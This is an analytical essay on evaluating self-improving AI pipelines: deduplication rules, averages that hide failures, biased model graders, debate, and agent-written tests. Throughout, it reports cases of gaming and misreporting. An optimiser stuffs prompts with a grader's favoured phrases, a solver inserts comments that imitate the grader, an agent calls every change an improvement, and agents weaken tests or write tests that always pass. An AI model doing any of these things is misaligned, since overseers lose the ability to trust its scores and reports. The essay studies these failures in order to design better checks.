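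Role separation also cannot repair a wrong answer key. If the labels reward deleting the tax rules, a draft that deletes them can pass the mechanical checks and raise the pass rate. The reviewer might object, but its role is to assess the draft's text, and PROCTOR relies on the test results to judge correctness. Those results depend partly on language models, which grade the free-form answers and the written explanations in the compliance suites. If the grading is unreliable, so is a fixed rule that compares the resulting pass rates.

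### Thirteen rejections

Across about fifty iterations on the ten suites, Wahi counts 13 occasions when PROCTOR's gates rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The draft told the product to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The draft contained too many examples | 2 |
| The draft replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The product passed a canary case | 1 |

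The six reversals are the strongest evidence for testing a change after a model has approved it. All six drafts had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer, but the pass rate then fell, in one instance from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi explains that the reviewer reads a draft's text and can't know how the product will behave. Some of the smaller drops may have been chance, because one test case is worth more than ten points in the smallest suite and repeated runs could differ by a case. Wahi doesn't give the total number of approvals, so the reviewer's error rate is unknown.

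The other entries need more caution. The table lists the placeholder incident as a rejection, but according to the report's own account, the gate accepted the broken prompt and a person discovered it later, so the incident is evidence for the human audit rather than the gate.

The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed up to three examples per change, while the mechanical check allowed only one. An optimiser could follow its instructions and still fail the check. The mismatch only led to a retry, but it shows why the instructions and the check should read their limits from the same file.

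When the reviewer rejects a draft, the optimiser can revise it up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. The final draft may be better, or only better suited to this reviewer. Wahi acknowledges that this recreates the problem PROCTOR was built to contain inside PROCTOR itself, and that limiting the number of attempts only reduces the problem.

The count doesn't show how much the gates improved the finished prompts. Wahi reports no comparison with a loop that had no gates, and leaves the comparison between PROCTOR and a control optimiser to a companion paper. In the hundred-case run with full cost records, no gate rejected anything.

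## Duplicates, counts and averages that mislead

A grader can judge every item correctly and still report a misleading total, because a count such as "85 bugs found" or "200 new ideas" also depends on the identity rule used to decide when two items are the same. A rule that is too fine counts reworded copies as new items, while one that is too coarse merges separate problems, so a backlog can shrink even when nobody has fixed anything.

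### One hundred reports of forty faults

In an invented example, a pipeline searches a program for faults and files 100 reports, which describe 40 distinct faults. It reports 25 of the faults once and the other 15 five times each. In every group of five, two reports are identical and the other three are each worded differently. The 40 faults lie in 12 source files.

| Two reports are the same if | Calculation | Count |
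|---|---|---|
| Their text is identical (strict rule) | 25 + 15 × 4 | 85 |
| One repair fixes both (correct rule) | 25 + 15 | 40 |
| They concern the same source file (loose rule) | 12 files | 12 |

Suppose a gate rewards the strict count. One candidate finds five more faults and reports each of them once, for a count of 90. Another finds nothing new but never repeats its wording, so all 100 of its reports count and the gate accepts it. This doesn't require intent, because a setting that makes the language model's wording more varied would have the same effect.

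If the goal is a short backlog, the loose rule gives a better score instead. Suppose the pipeline closes each entry after repairing one of the faults grouped under it. Twelve repairs then empty the backlog but leave 28 faults in the program. A pipeline that could edit its own rule could show progress without repairing anything, because switching from the correct rule to the loose one cuts the backlog from 40 to 12.

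A deduplication rule can give the correct total and still be wrong, because its errors can cancel out. If there are 40 distinct faults, a rule that wrongly merges ten pairs of them and counts ten others twice still gives a total of 40.

### Crashes that count as unique

A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records the ones that crash it. Many of those crashes come from the same bug. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), the popular fuzzer AFL counts a crash as unique if the program took a step between two pieces of code that it took in no earlier crash, or skipped a step that it took in every earlier crash. AFL can therefore count one bug twice when two inputs reach it by different routes.

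*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked this rule against bug fixes. AFL's rule had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. A variant called AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. A gate that compared crash counts would have recorded a large improvement.

Another common rule compares stack hashes, which are fingerprints of the function calls in progress when the program crashed. It over-counted less, averaging about 46 hashes per bug where AFL's rule might give 500. But roughly 16% of the hashes from one bug also came from another, so the rule also counted some different bugs as the same one. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) notes that the rule also fails on stack overflows, because these corrupt the record of calls that the fingerprint depends on.

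### A location rule and a vote

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that found 28 security flaws in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The system treats two crashes as duplicates if they occur at the same line of the same file. If the locations differ, three language models compare the crash reports, and the system merges them if at least two models label them redundant.

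The vote can merge more crashes but never reviews pairs that the location rule has already merged, so two different flaws that crash at the same line of a shared function stay merged. The contest's scoring penalizes both missed duplicates and wrong merges. Redundant submissions lower a multiplier on the team's points, while a team that wrongly merges a flaw forfeits up to two points for proving that it exists. A team could tune its rule to favor whichever error loses fewer points, though the design doesn't show that any team did.

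The contest organisers also ran their own check, testing each patch against the valid proofs that all the teams had submitted for that flaw. A patch that blocked only its own team's crashing input would fail if another team had found a different way to trigger the flaw.

### From 109,913 programs to 1,065

In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) ran a loop in which a language model designed image-recognition networks and then trained on its own best designs. Their starting collection held 109,913 network programs. Removing near-duplicates left 1,065, or about 1%. Many of the discarded programs repeated a design with different settings, comments or variable names.

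Khalid and colleagues' rule splits each program into overlapping runs of ten tokens (the words and symbols of the code). Two programs are near-duplicates if they share more than 90% of all the distinct runs found in either. The same overlap formula rejected precise quotations in Wahi's contract suites, and here small edits can bring a copy below the threshold. A program of 500 tokens has 491 runs. If the tokens preserve variable names, renaming a variable that appears in three widely separated places changes 30 runs, so the two versions share 461 of 521 distinct runs, or 88%, and the copy counts as new. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent programs in different styles may pass as novel, and that different designs with similar code may be treated as duplicates.

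The filter was still useful, because without it the loop added 220 distinct designs over 22 cycles instead of 455, with almost the same accuracy. But "distinct" here means that a program's text differs from what came before, so some of the 455 may not be new designs. One closely resembles ResNet, a well-known network. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the model derived the pattern again through the loop, though the pattern could also have come from the model's earlier training on public code. They describe only four designs in detail, so the number of familiar designs among the 455 is unknown.

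They also cite the rise in novel designs per cycle, from 1 to as many as 40, as evidence that the search was widening. Two other changes could have produced this rise. A design counted only if it exceeded 40% accuracy after one pass through the training data, and the share of working designs that did so grew from 2% to more than 90%. From the eleventh cycle, the loop also adjusted the number of candidates it generated so that at least 30 would qualify. Because the count can grow with the number of attempts, it is weak evidence of variety unless it is divided by that number.

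### Ideas that are new only in wording

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each topic. Their program converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. They chose that threshold after inspecting examples. About 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained, and the share of new ideas fell with each batch.

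The 5% figure depends on how many ideas the program generates. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) used the same program to generate 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 (28%) were distinct. Generating eight times as many ideas produced only about 45% more distinct ones, although a dashboard that counted raw output would have shown an eightfold gain.

Ideas that differ from one another may still be old, so the program searches a database for the ten papers most similar to each proposal and asks a language model whether any of them substantially matches it. This check removes only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, 36 newly generated by this program and 14 published as examples in two earlier studies. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the method copied earlier work or borrowed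 a significant part of it without credit, and the earlier work's authors confirmed the finding. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure is 36%. One proposal renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" as a "resonance graph", and its other steps also matched those of an existing paper.

Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have made them more likely to see it. Researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more on a five-point scale, and the 24% reflects these changes. The experts didn't search human-written proposals in the same way, so the result doesn't show that language models borrow more than people do.

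It does show that the automatic check misses a lot. In a separate test on 480 deliberately disguised copies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 88.8% when it was given the source paper, but only 51.3% when it had to search for the paper first. The main weakness was therefore the search. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a novelty checker for mathematical theorems, where the coverage of the theorem indexes limited how many known results it could find. The opposite error can occur when the index already contains the paper under review, because the checker can match the paper with itself and reject it as a duplicate.

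### Discoveries that follow from earlier ones

Two findings can differ in meaning and still amount to one discovery if the first implies the second. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising results, has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is before and after testing it on the data. If the estimate changes enough, the system counts a surprise, and it uses these changes to guide the search. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that the estimate made before each test never takes earlier findings into account.

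Showing the model the most similar earlier findings before asking it about a hypothesis reduced the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses from about 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but other hypotheses became surprising, so the net drop was 37%. Human experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

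Changing what a pipeline is rewarded for may not change its results much. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the reward to use the updated beliefs, the search found almost the same number of surprises under those beliefs as before. The yield rose by 31% on average when they changed how the search chose its next hypothesis. The new procedure skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief about them, and preferred those least similar to earlier work. But they measured this gain with the same kind of belief estimate that the new procedure uses to choose hypotheses, so it isn't independent evidence of more real discoveries.

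### When the average favours the wrong version

Averages merge groups, much as a coarse identity rule merges faults, so small gains across many groups can hide a collapse in one. Duplicates also distort averages. If 20 of the support desk's 100 messages are near-copies of one billing question, revising the prompt to answer that question correctly raises the score by 20 points.

Srinivasan and Paragiri observed this in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), when an AI agent worked on the fire component of an ecosystem model. The model predicted too much burning in several regions with few fires. Lowering its predictions corrected those regions but could worsen the results for northern boreal forests, where large areas do burn. In one run, the agent produced two versions of such a change.

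| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

Averaging can hide the loss. If the global score were an unweighted average of the scores from twenty regions (an invented number), a loss of 0.086 in each of two regions would be cancelled out by a gain of just under 0.01 in each of the other eighteen.

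Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the global score was noisy and also favored the wrong version. But they describe the difference of 0.0007 as within noise, which supports a more modest reading, that the two versions effectively tied on the global score and the regional scores broke the tie. A gate that always takes the higher number would still have chosen the aggressive version. They present the case as one clean instance and leave open how often it happens.

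A separate program made the final decision, with advice from a language model that examined the regional results. This prevented the agent from approving its own work, but the agent and the adviser were both GPT-5.5, so they may miss the same problems.

### Ninety-five per cent accuracy and no cases found

Accuracy is an average over all cases, so it can hide a complete failure on the rare ones. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by MGH CLAI, a clinical AI group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a pipeline that repeatedly rewrote its own prompts for detecting symptoms. One symptom, brain fog after COVID, had a prevalence of 3%. At one point, the system reached 95% accuracy on this symptom without finding a single case.

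Answering "no" for every patient would have scored 97%. The table below applies the same rates to 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the symptom, and adds an invented system that correctly classifies 90% of patients in each group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real cases found and the share of unaffected patients cleared.

| System | Cases found, of 30 | False alarms, of 970 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
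|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 97% | 50% |
| 95% accurate, finds no cases | 0 | 20 | 95% | 49% |
| Invented screening system | 27 | 97 | 90% | 90% |

A gate based on accuracy would replace the only useful system with one that never raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy ranks the three systems sensibly but doesn't show that 97 of the screening system's 124 alarms are false. An operator needs to see the missed cases and the false alarms separately.

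MGH CLAI blames the collapse on pursuing better scores. The group also mentions selecting versions by F1, which is zero when a system finds no cases, so accuracy may explain only why the failure was easy to overlook. Small numbers of positive cases probably contributed. The share of cases found swung between 100% and zero from one iteration to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms. In a test set with three positive cases, a single case changes that share by 33 percentage points.

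A second agent that tried to correct the prompts during the run made the swings worse. Choosing the best iteration after the run prevented the collapse. The chosen prompts beat expert-written word lists by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain, though a large percentage gain is easier from a low starting point. Choosing the best of many iterations also brings back the winner's curse, so the chosen prompt needs a test on fresh cases.

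### Settling the rules before the run

Before the loop starts, the operator should set the rule for deciding whether two reports describe the same bug, and keep it where the optimising system can't edit it. The most reliable rules depend on evidence outside the reports, such as the developers' patches used in *FuzzerAid* (2022). If an input crashes the program before a patch but not after it, the crash belongs to the bug that the patch repaired. Rewording a report can't change the result. But the test requires a patch, and a broad patch may repair two bugs at once, so it suits occasional audits better than nightly scoring. If the rule has to change during a run, the operator should recount the earlier rounds under the new rule, or the change may look like progress.

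Rules that merge reports by similarity need to be checked by hand. The 100 reports in the opening example form 4,950 pairs, and only 150 of those pairs describe the same fault. A rule that never merged anything would be right about 97% of pairs, the same problem as in the brain-fog example. A reviewer should therefore check a sample of merged pairs for wrong merges, which show that the rule is too coarse, and a separate sample of unmerged pairs for missed duplicates, which show that it is too fine. Many of the sampled unmerged pairs should come from just below the merging threshold, where missed duplicates are most likely.

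To catch drops that an average hides, the operator can list the important groups in advance and have the gate compare each group's score as well as the total. Rejecting a candidate for any apparent drop would be too strict, because with twenty independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. The operator can run the unchanged incumbent repeatedly to measure how much each group's score varies, then have the gate allow for that variation. The average can still hide a drop in a group that isn't on the list.

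## When the grader is a language model

A script can check whether two categories match, but not whether an explanation is sound or a reply will help an annoyed customer. Many pipelines use a second language model for these judgements. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) sorted 50 published agent loops by their main check. Eleven (22%) relied on a model grader, while 35 (70%) used an automatic check such as an exact comparison or a formatting rule.

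### From a rubric to a number

A model grader reads a rubric (the written criteria), the output to be judged and sometimes a reference answer. It writes a reply, and a program extracts the score from that reply.

Other pipelines use the grader's probabilities instead of its written verdict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ask the grader whether an answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two possible replies:

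score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Some pipelines accept an answer if the grader's score exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold makes the grading stricter. One way to produce the score is to ask the grader several times and average its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked their grader eight times about each solution, so six favourable verdicts gave a score of 0.75.

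### Why a steady bias does more harm than random error

Suppose the support desk also has a model write replies, and a grader rates each reply from 1 to 10. Each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The grader also adds half a point to any reply that opens with an apology, whether or not an apology is needed.

Averaging across 100 replies cancels most of the random error. The difference between two prompts' average ratings then has a random error of about 0.14, but a prompt that puts an apology in every reply gains the full 0.5 bonus. With 10,000 replies, the random error shrinks to 0.014 and the bonus stays the same. A constant added to every rating would cancel when the gate compares two prompts, but this bonus doesn't, because a prompt can change how many replies earn it.

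Yue and Vance measured the difference between patterned and random errors in 814 training runs. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders were language models without an answer key, and they tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia.

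With one grader at its strictest setting, Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse 98% of the questions about capitals of former states that it could previously answer, even though none of those questions appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of the answers.

Only twelve of the model's correct training answers concerned such capitals, and the grader had rejected eleven of them. To test whether those verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another grader's rejections and changed only the verdicts on these twelve answers. The model refused questions about 31% of the unseen capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were.

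Random rejections did much less damage. At a more lenient setting, where graders accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model lost 42% and 38% of these capitals with two of the four graders, but only 4–5% with equally strict random rejections. Wrong acceptances without a pattern barely spread beyond the training questions. The model memorised them, but its wrong answers to new questions were accepted no more often than chance.

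The lost category shows up only when the results are broken down by kind of question. Overall, models trained by the strict graders refused to give answers they knew on 25.5 of every hundred new questions, close to the 26.6 for models trained with random rejections. These experiments changed a model's weights, and a loop that rewrites prompts may behave differently, but a written rule can also extend a grader's doubt to every case of the same kind.

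### Tidy code, stray semicolons and missing phrases

The graders in Wahi's field report had systematic biases of this kind. In the code-quality suite, they favoured code that looked tidy. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The grader gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The grader also gave a 4 to a screen component that never closed its event subscriptions, while the expert gave it 2.

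A third piece of code contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The grader gave it a 4 and described the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant lines but misjudged them, so Wahi doubts that telling a grader to read more carefully would help.

Another grader failed a model for not flagging a stray semicolon in a contract clause, even though the model had flagged the clause's serious defect, an unlawful 36-month term with automatic renewal. Wahi attributes this to the grader misjudging severity, but he doesn't report what the reference answer required. The reference answer may have contributed, since a faulty one elsewhere in his suites required the model to flag a full stop.

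Graders also failed sound reasoning because of its wording. In one case, the model and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The model explained that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reviewer wrote that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The grader failed the model's explanation for lacking a stock phrase.

### Passing by vocabulary

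A grader that rewards stock phrases gives the optimiser an easy way to raise the score. In the compliance suites, a model grader compared each explanation with the reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

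If the new wording had no value of its own, none of the 56.9-point rise reflects better quality. The mismatch was visible because the suites scored detection and explanation separately. A single combined score would have shown only an improvement.

Wahi writes that the optimiser observed the grader's preference, but he quotes no recorded reasoning, so the case doesn't establish deliberate exploitation.

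Wahi gives no case counts, so the two percentages should be read with care. The compliance suites had between 9 and 19 cases, and no suite of that size can produce both 23.1% and 80.0% on the same cases. The lower figure fits 3 of 13, for example, and the higher one 12 of 15. He may have pooled several suites, or the set of scored explanations may have changed between the two measurements, which could account for part of the rise.

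*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an earlier example of this effect, a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly revised essays using a model grader's feedback. The grader's scores rose while the essays' actual quality stagnated or fell. A bad revision may spoil one essay, but Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later outputs. The operator can, however, read the instruction and remove it.

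### Six rounds of repair

Wahi tried to fix the lenient code grader by rewriting its instructions. After each change, he compared its ratings with the reference scores for all 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches, of 54 | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
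| 3 | Score limits for code that leaks memory | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, with the same rubric | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 added the obvious corrections, including limits aimed at the two kinds of leak the grader had excused, but agreement never rose above its starting point. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the reply. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the text before it, so reasons can't influence a score that comes first. The model may instead produce reasons that fit the score. Wahi concludes that a grader can ignore a rubric but can't avoid a fixed order of output.

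The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Round 6 gained five matches over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Repeated runs in Wahi's suites typically differed by at most one case, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gain, but the choice of directories might. Even if the new order gained five matches and lost none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in sixteen if order made no difference. If it also lost some matches, the evidence is weaker. The lower mean error also supports this, but it comes from the same single run.

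Another reason for doubt is that a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so most of the agreement in the table is with another model.

This also affects how to read Wahi's warning about overfitting. He tuned the grader's prompt on a subset of 15 directories (one passage says ten), presumably the same 15 that had human scores. The grader matched the human scores 80% of the time on that subset, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full suite. That is 12 matches in the subset and 28 overall, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39 directories, or 41%. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could the switch from human reference scores to a model's, and we can't tell which from these figures.

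Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it's worth trying with any grader. According to Wahi, the most valuable follow-up would be to replicate this result with other model families.

### A grader that can't see the outcome

A fair grader can still lack the evidence it needs. Park and Choi tested this by having an AI agent edit a small website to increase signups. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the page: whether it had a clear signup button, its size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks, and Park and Choi confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach the simulator.

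In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change and a gate accepted or rejected it. Park and Choi compared three gates, with three runs for each:

- The agent's own verdict. The gate accepted any actual edit that the agent described as an improvement.
- A separate grader. A stronger model read the complete files, the proposed change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
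- The measured result. The gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The website began with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Gate | Changes accepted per run | Share of non-improving changes accepted | Share of improvements accepted | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate grader | 3.0 | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
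| Measured result | 2.7 | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, although 56% of them failed to raise signups. In one run where the agent judged its own changes, three early changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise above the button, an email field and a named testimonial. Signups fell to 91, but the run's record listed six improvements in a row.

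The separate grader did better, but it still accepted 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. Park and Choi say in one place that its decisions were effectively unrelated to the results, and in another that it discriminated in the right direction. Eighteen changes are too few to tell which description is right, because a grader that accepted nine of them at random would accept at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time.

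The measured gate's perfect record follows from its rule, so it isn't a finding. Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress. Their registered plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that count every gate scored zero, because all the bad changes that got through on this task lowered signups. Counting those losses is sensible, and Park and Choi report both versions.

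### Information and skill

Park and Choi ran a control to find out whether the separate grader lacked information or ability. They kept the same kinds of gate but changed the goal to five requirements that anyone could check in the files, including an email field, exactly three steps, and text of 40 to 80 words. The separate grader now accepted every change that met more requirements and rejected every one that didn't. The gate that used the agent's own verdict still accepted every change, and half of those changes achieved nothing.

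An earlier version of the experiment also suggests this. When the grader saw shortened files and no record of what had changed, 17% of the changes it accepted on this visible task were useless. That fell to zero when the grader saw complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts.

The signup task gave the grader every feature that the simulator used, but not the formula that related those features to signups. The formula was invented, so knowledge of real websites might not have helped. The design therefore made a poor result likely. Park and Choi defend the design by citing research on online experiments, where most ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measure or harmed it.

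The control supports the limited conclusion that a stronger grader can't make up for facts missing from both its input and its training. Providing the facts doesn't help either if nobody checks them, as the agent's own verdict showed. For a pipeline whose goal lies outside the text, such as higher sales or fewer repeat complaints, improving access to results is a higher priority than improving the grader.

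The measured gate still worked when Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed. Final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received detailed results, a small difference for three runs.

### Panels can share a blind spot

A panel of graders averages out errors that its members make independently, but not errors they share. In Yue and Vance's study, four graders from four developers often rejected the same correct answers. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three did too in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five graders still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve crucial training answers, and training against it removed 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals from the two models tested.

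Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking, two model graders from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a set of 23 difficult cases where they agreed, the human label contradicted both graders in five. Most of the human checks were on hard cases, so this isn't an estimate of the graders' usual accuracy.

Yue and Vance also tried a grader that treated all kinds of question alike. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned credit. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. They refused only 9% and 11% of the capitals they had known. The method teaches a model when to abstain but doesn't teach it new facts.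 An overconfident model also needs a stricter cut-off, and the operator needs some labelled questions to set it.

### Debate under optimisation pressure

Debate gives the grader an opponent's arguments as well as the original answer. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker, fixed model graded its solutions. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The solver earned r, the share of the grader's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic earned 1 − r. The researchers measured true accuracy with an answer key, which they did not use to train either version.

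| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Single grader | 72.6% |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

With the single grader, the solver's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the grader or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Averaging eight votes didn't prevent this, because the same text influenced every vote. With a critic, the grader's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

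Staying reliable for longer matters more than the two extra points, because an operator without an answer key can't tell when to stop. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. Equal numbers of training steps therefore don't mean equal pressure on the grader, and part of the delay may come from slower learning.

The critic could exploit the grader too. Without a word limit, it wrote at length and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited its replies to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the grader by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver respond restored much of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, they trained a critic with the true answers and rewarded it for convincing the grader of the correct verdict.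 The critic improved slowly, so a weak grader may fail to use correct information it is given.

Wahi proposes a more structured debate but hasn't tested it. One model would list the facts about a piece of code, a second would argue for a high score, a third would argue for a low one, and a fourth would decide. A confirmed critical memory leak would limit the robustness score to 2, however persuasive the defence. Similar limits in the rubric had no visible benefit in rounds 3 and 5 of his repair attempt. In the debate, the limit would be binding once the fourth model confirmed the leak, so the result would still depend on that model's judgement.

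### Where a model grader is the best available check

Model graders remain useful because the mechanical alternative can be worse. The word-overlap formula in Wahi's suites gave failing scores to precise quotations that human readers accepted. Some questions have no mechanical check. For example, an optimiser might add a twelve-month limit to a contract-review prompt. The rule is sound if it comes from a published standard, and overfitted if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. Its wording could be identical either way, so a text-matching program can't tell which it is. A model grader that has the standard and the failed cases can at least compare the rule with both.

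Graders do well when they can see the evidence directly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems that agents can solve by cheating, used GPT-5 to detect cheating. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheat. Larger codebases with more complex goals will probably be harder to grade, according to the paper, which cites other work where graders did worse on them.

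Better-informed graders also avoided the blind spot in Yue and Vance's study. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger grader, or with a small grader that was given the reference answers, never refused a question about a former state's capital that they had known. Yue and Vance suggest that operators who have only a weaker grader test it before training by running it on answers that are very likely correct and counting its rejections by kind of question.

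Macedo recommends using a different model as the grader from the one that did the work, and not treating the grader's opinion as equivalent to a mechanical check. The support desk could use a grader to check whether a reply answers the customer's question and follows the refund policy, because the question and the policy are both available as text. The desk would need its own records to tell whether the customer writes again within a week. Since those results arrive late, the desk could use the grader to choose which prompts to try on a small share of messages, then use the records to decide which one to keep.

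Measured results can also miss harm that a grader detects. In Park and Choi's experiment, one proposed change removed a verification step, and the separate grader rejected it because it would inflate the count with unverified signups. The study recorded the rejection as a mistake because the simulator counted seven more signups with the change, but a real business might well have agreed with the grader.

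## When the system writes its own tests

A script, an answer key or a model grader can be wrong, but in most pipelines the system under test can't rewrite it. According to *Veritas* (2026), which proposes a way to generate checks for agent tasks, the self-improving systems it cites all select versions with a program that existed before the loop began. Most everyday work tasks come without such a program, and writing one is slow and expensive. Letting the agent write the tests along with the product saves that time and expense, but the agent can then raise its score by writing easier tests as well as by improving the product.

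Suppose the support desk lets its program edit the hundred test messages as well as the prompt. The prompt passes 71 of the messages, including only 5 of the 20 hardest. If the program replaces those 20 with plainer messages and the prompt passes them all, the score rises to 86 although the prompt hasn't changed. There may even be a respectable reason for the edit, such as removing ambiguous messages.

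A test can also contain the same mistake as the product it checks. If a model wrongly classifies refund requests as delivery issues, it may write that rule into both the prompt and the expected answers. The prompt then passes, and more tests from the same model would only make the mistake look better supported.

*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, had two language models check each run directly for weakened tests, new tests that always pass, new tests that ignore the requested feature, and empty changes. Five of the seven agents did any of these things in at most 1.5% of runs. Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 did them more often, and *TensorBench* treats their pass rates as loose upper bounds on the work they completed. But the reviewing models didn't have to solve the tasks themselves, so they could easily miss a test that makes the same mistake as the code it checks.

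### Tests written from faulty code

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often tests written for faulty code treat the fault as correct. They asked eleven language models to write tests for 318 faulty Java methods (small units of code) from open-source projects, then ran every test on both the faulty method and its repaired version. A test endorses the fault if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, and it catches the fault if the reverse happens.

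One Java method compares two pieces of text and should treat them as equal if they contain the same characters. The faulty version returned "not equal" whenever Java stored the two in different formats, and a model that read this code wrote a test requiring that result.

| What the model saw | Tests that endorse the fault | Tests that catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
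| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description that a model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| That description and the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

Most tests did neither, often because they exercised behaviour that the two versions share. But when the models were given faulty code, more tests required the faulty behaviour than caught it. Tests that require a fault do extra damage in a loop, because a later repair will fail them and the gate may reject it. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes that pipelines can also lose tests that expose defects when they discard tests that fail on the current code.

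Replacing the code with a description helped, but adding the description while leaving the code visible made little difference. With the description alone, the tests caught the fault in only about 73 of the 318 methods on average, up from 45. Using a better model may not solve the problem, because the models that most often caught faults after reading repaired code also tended to be the ones that most often wrote tests treating the faults as correct behavior after reading faulty code (a correlation of 0.72).

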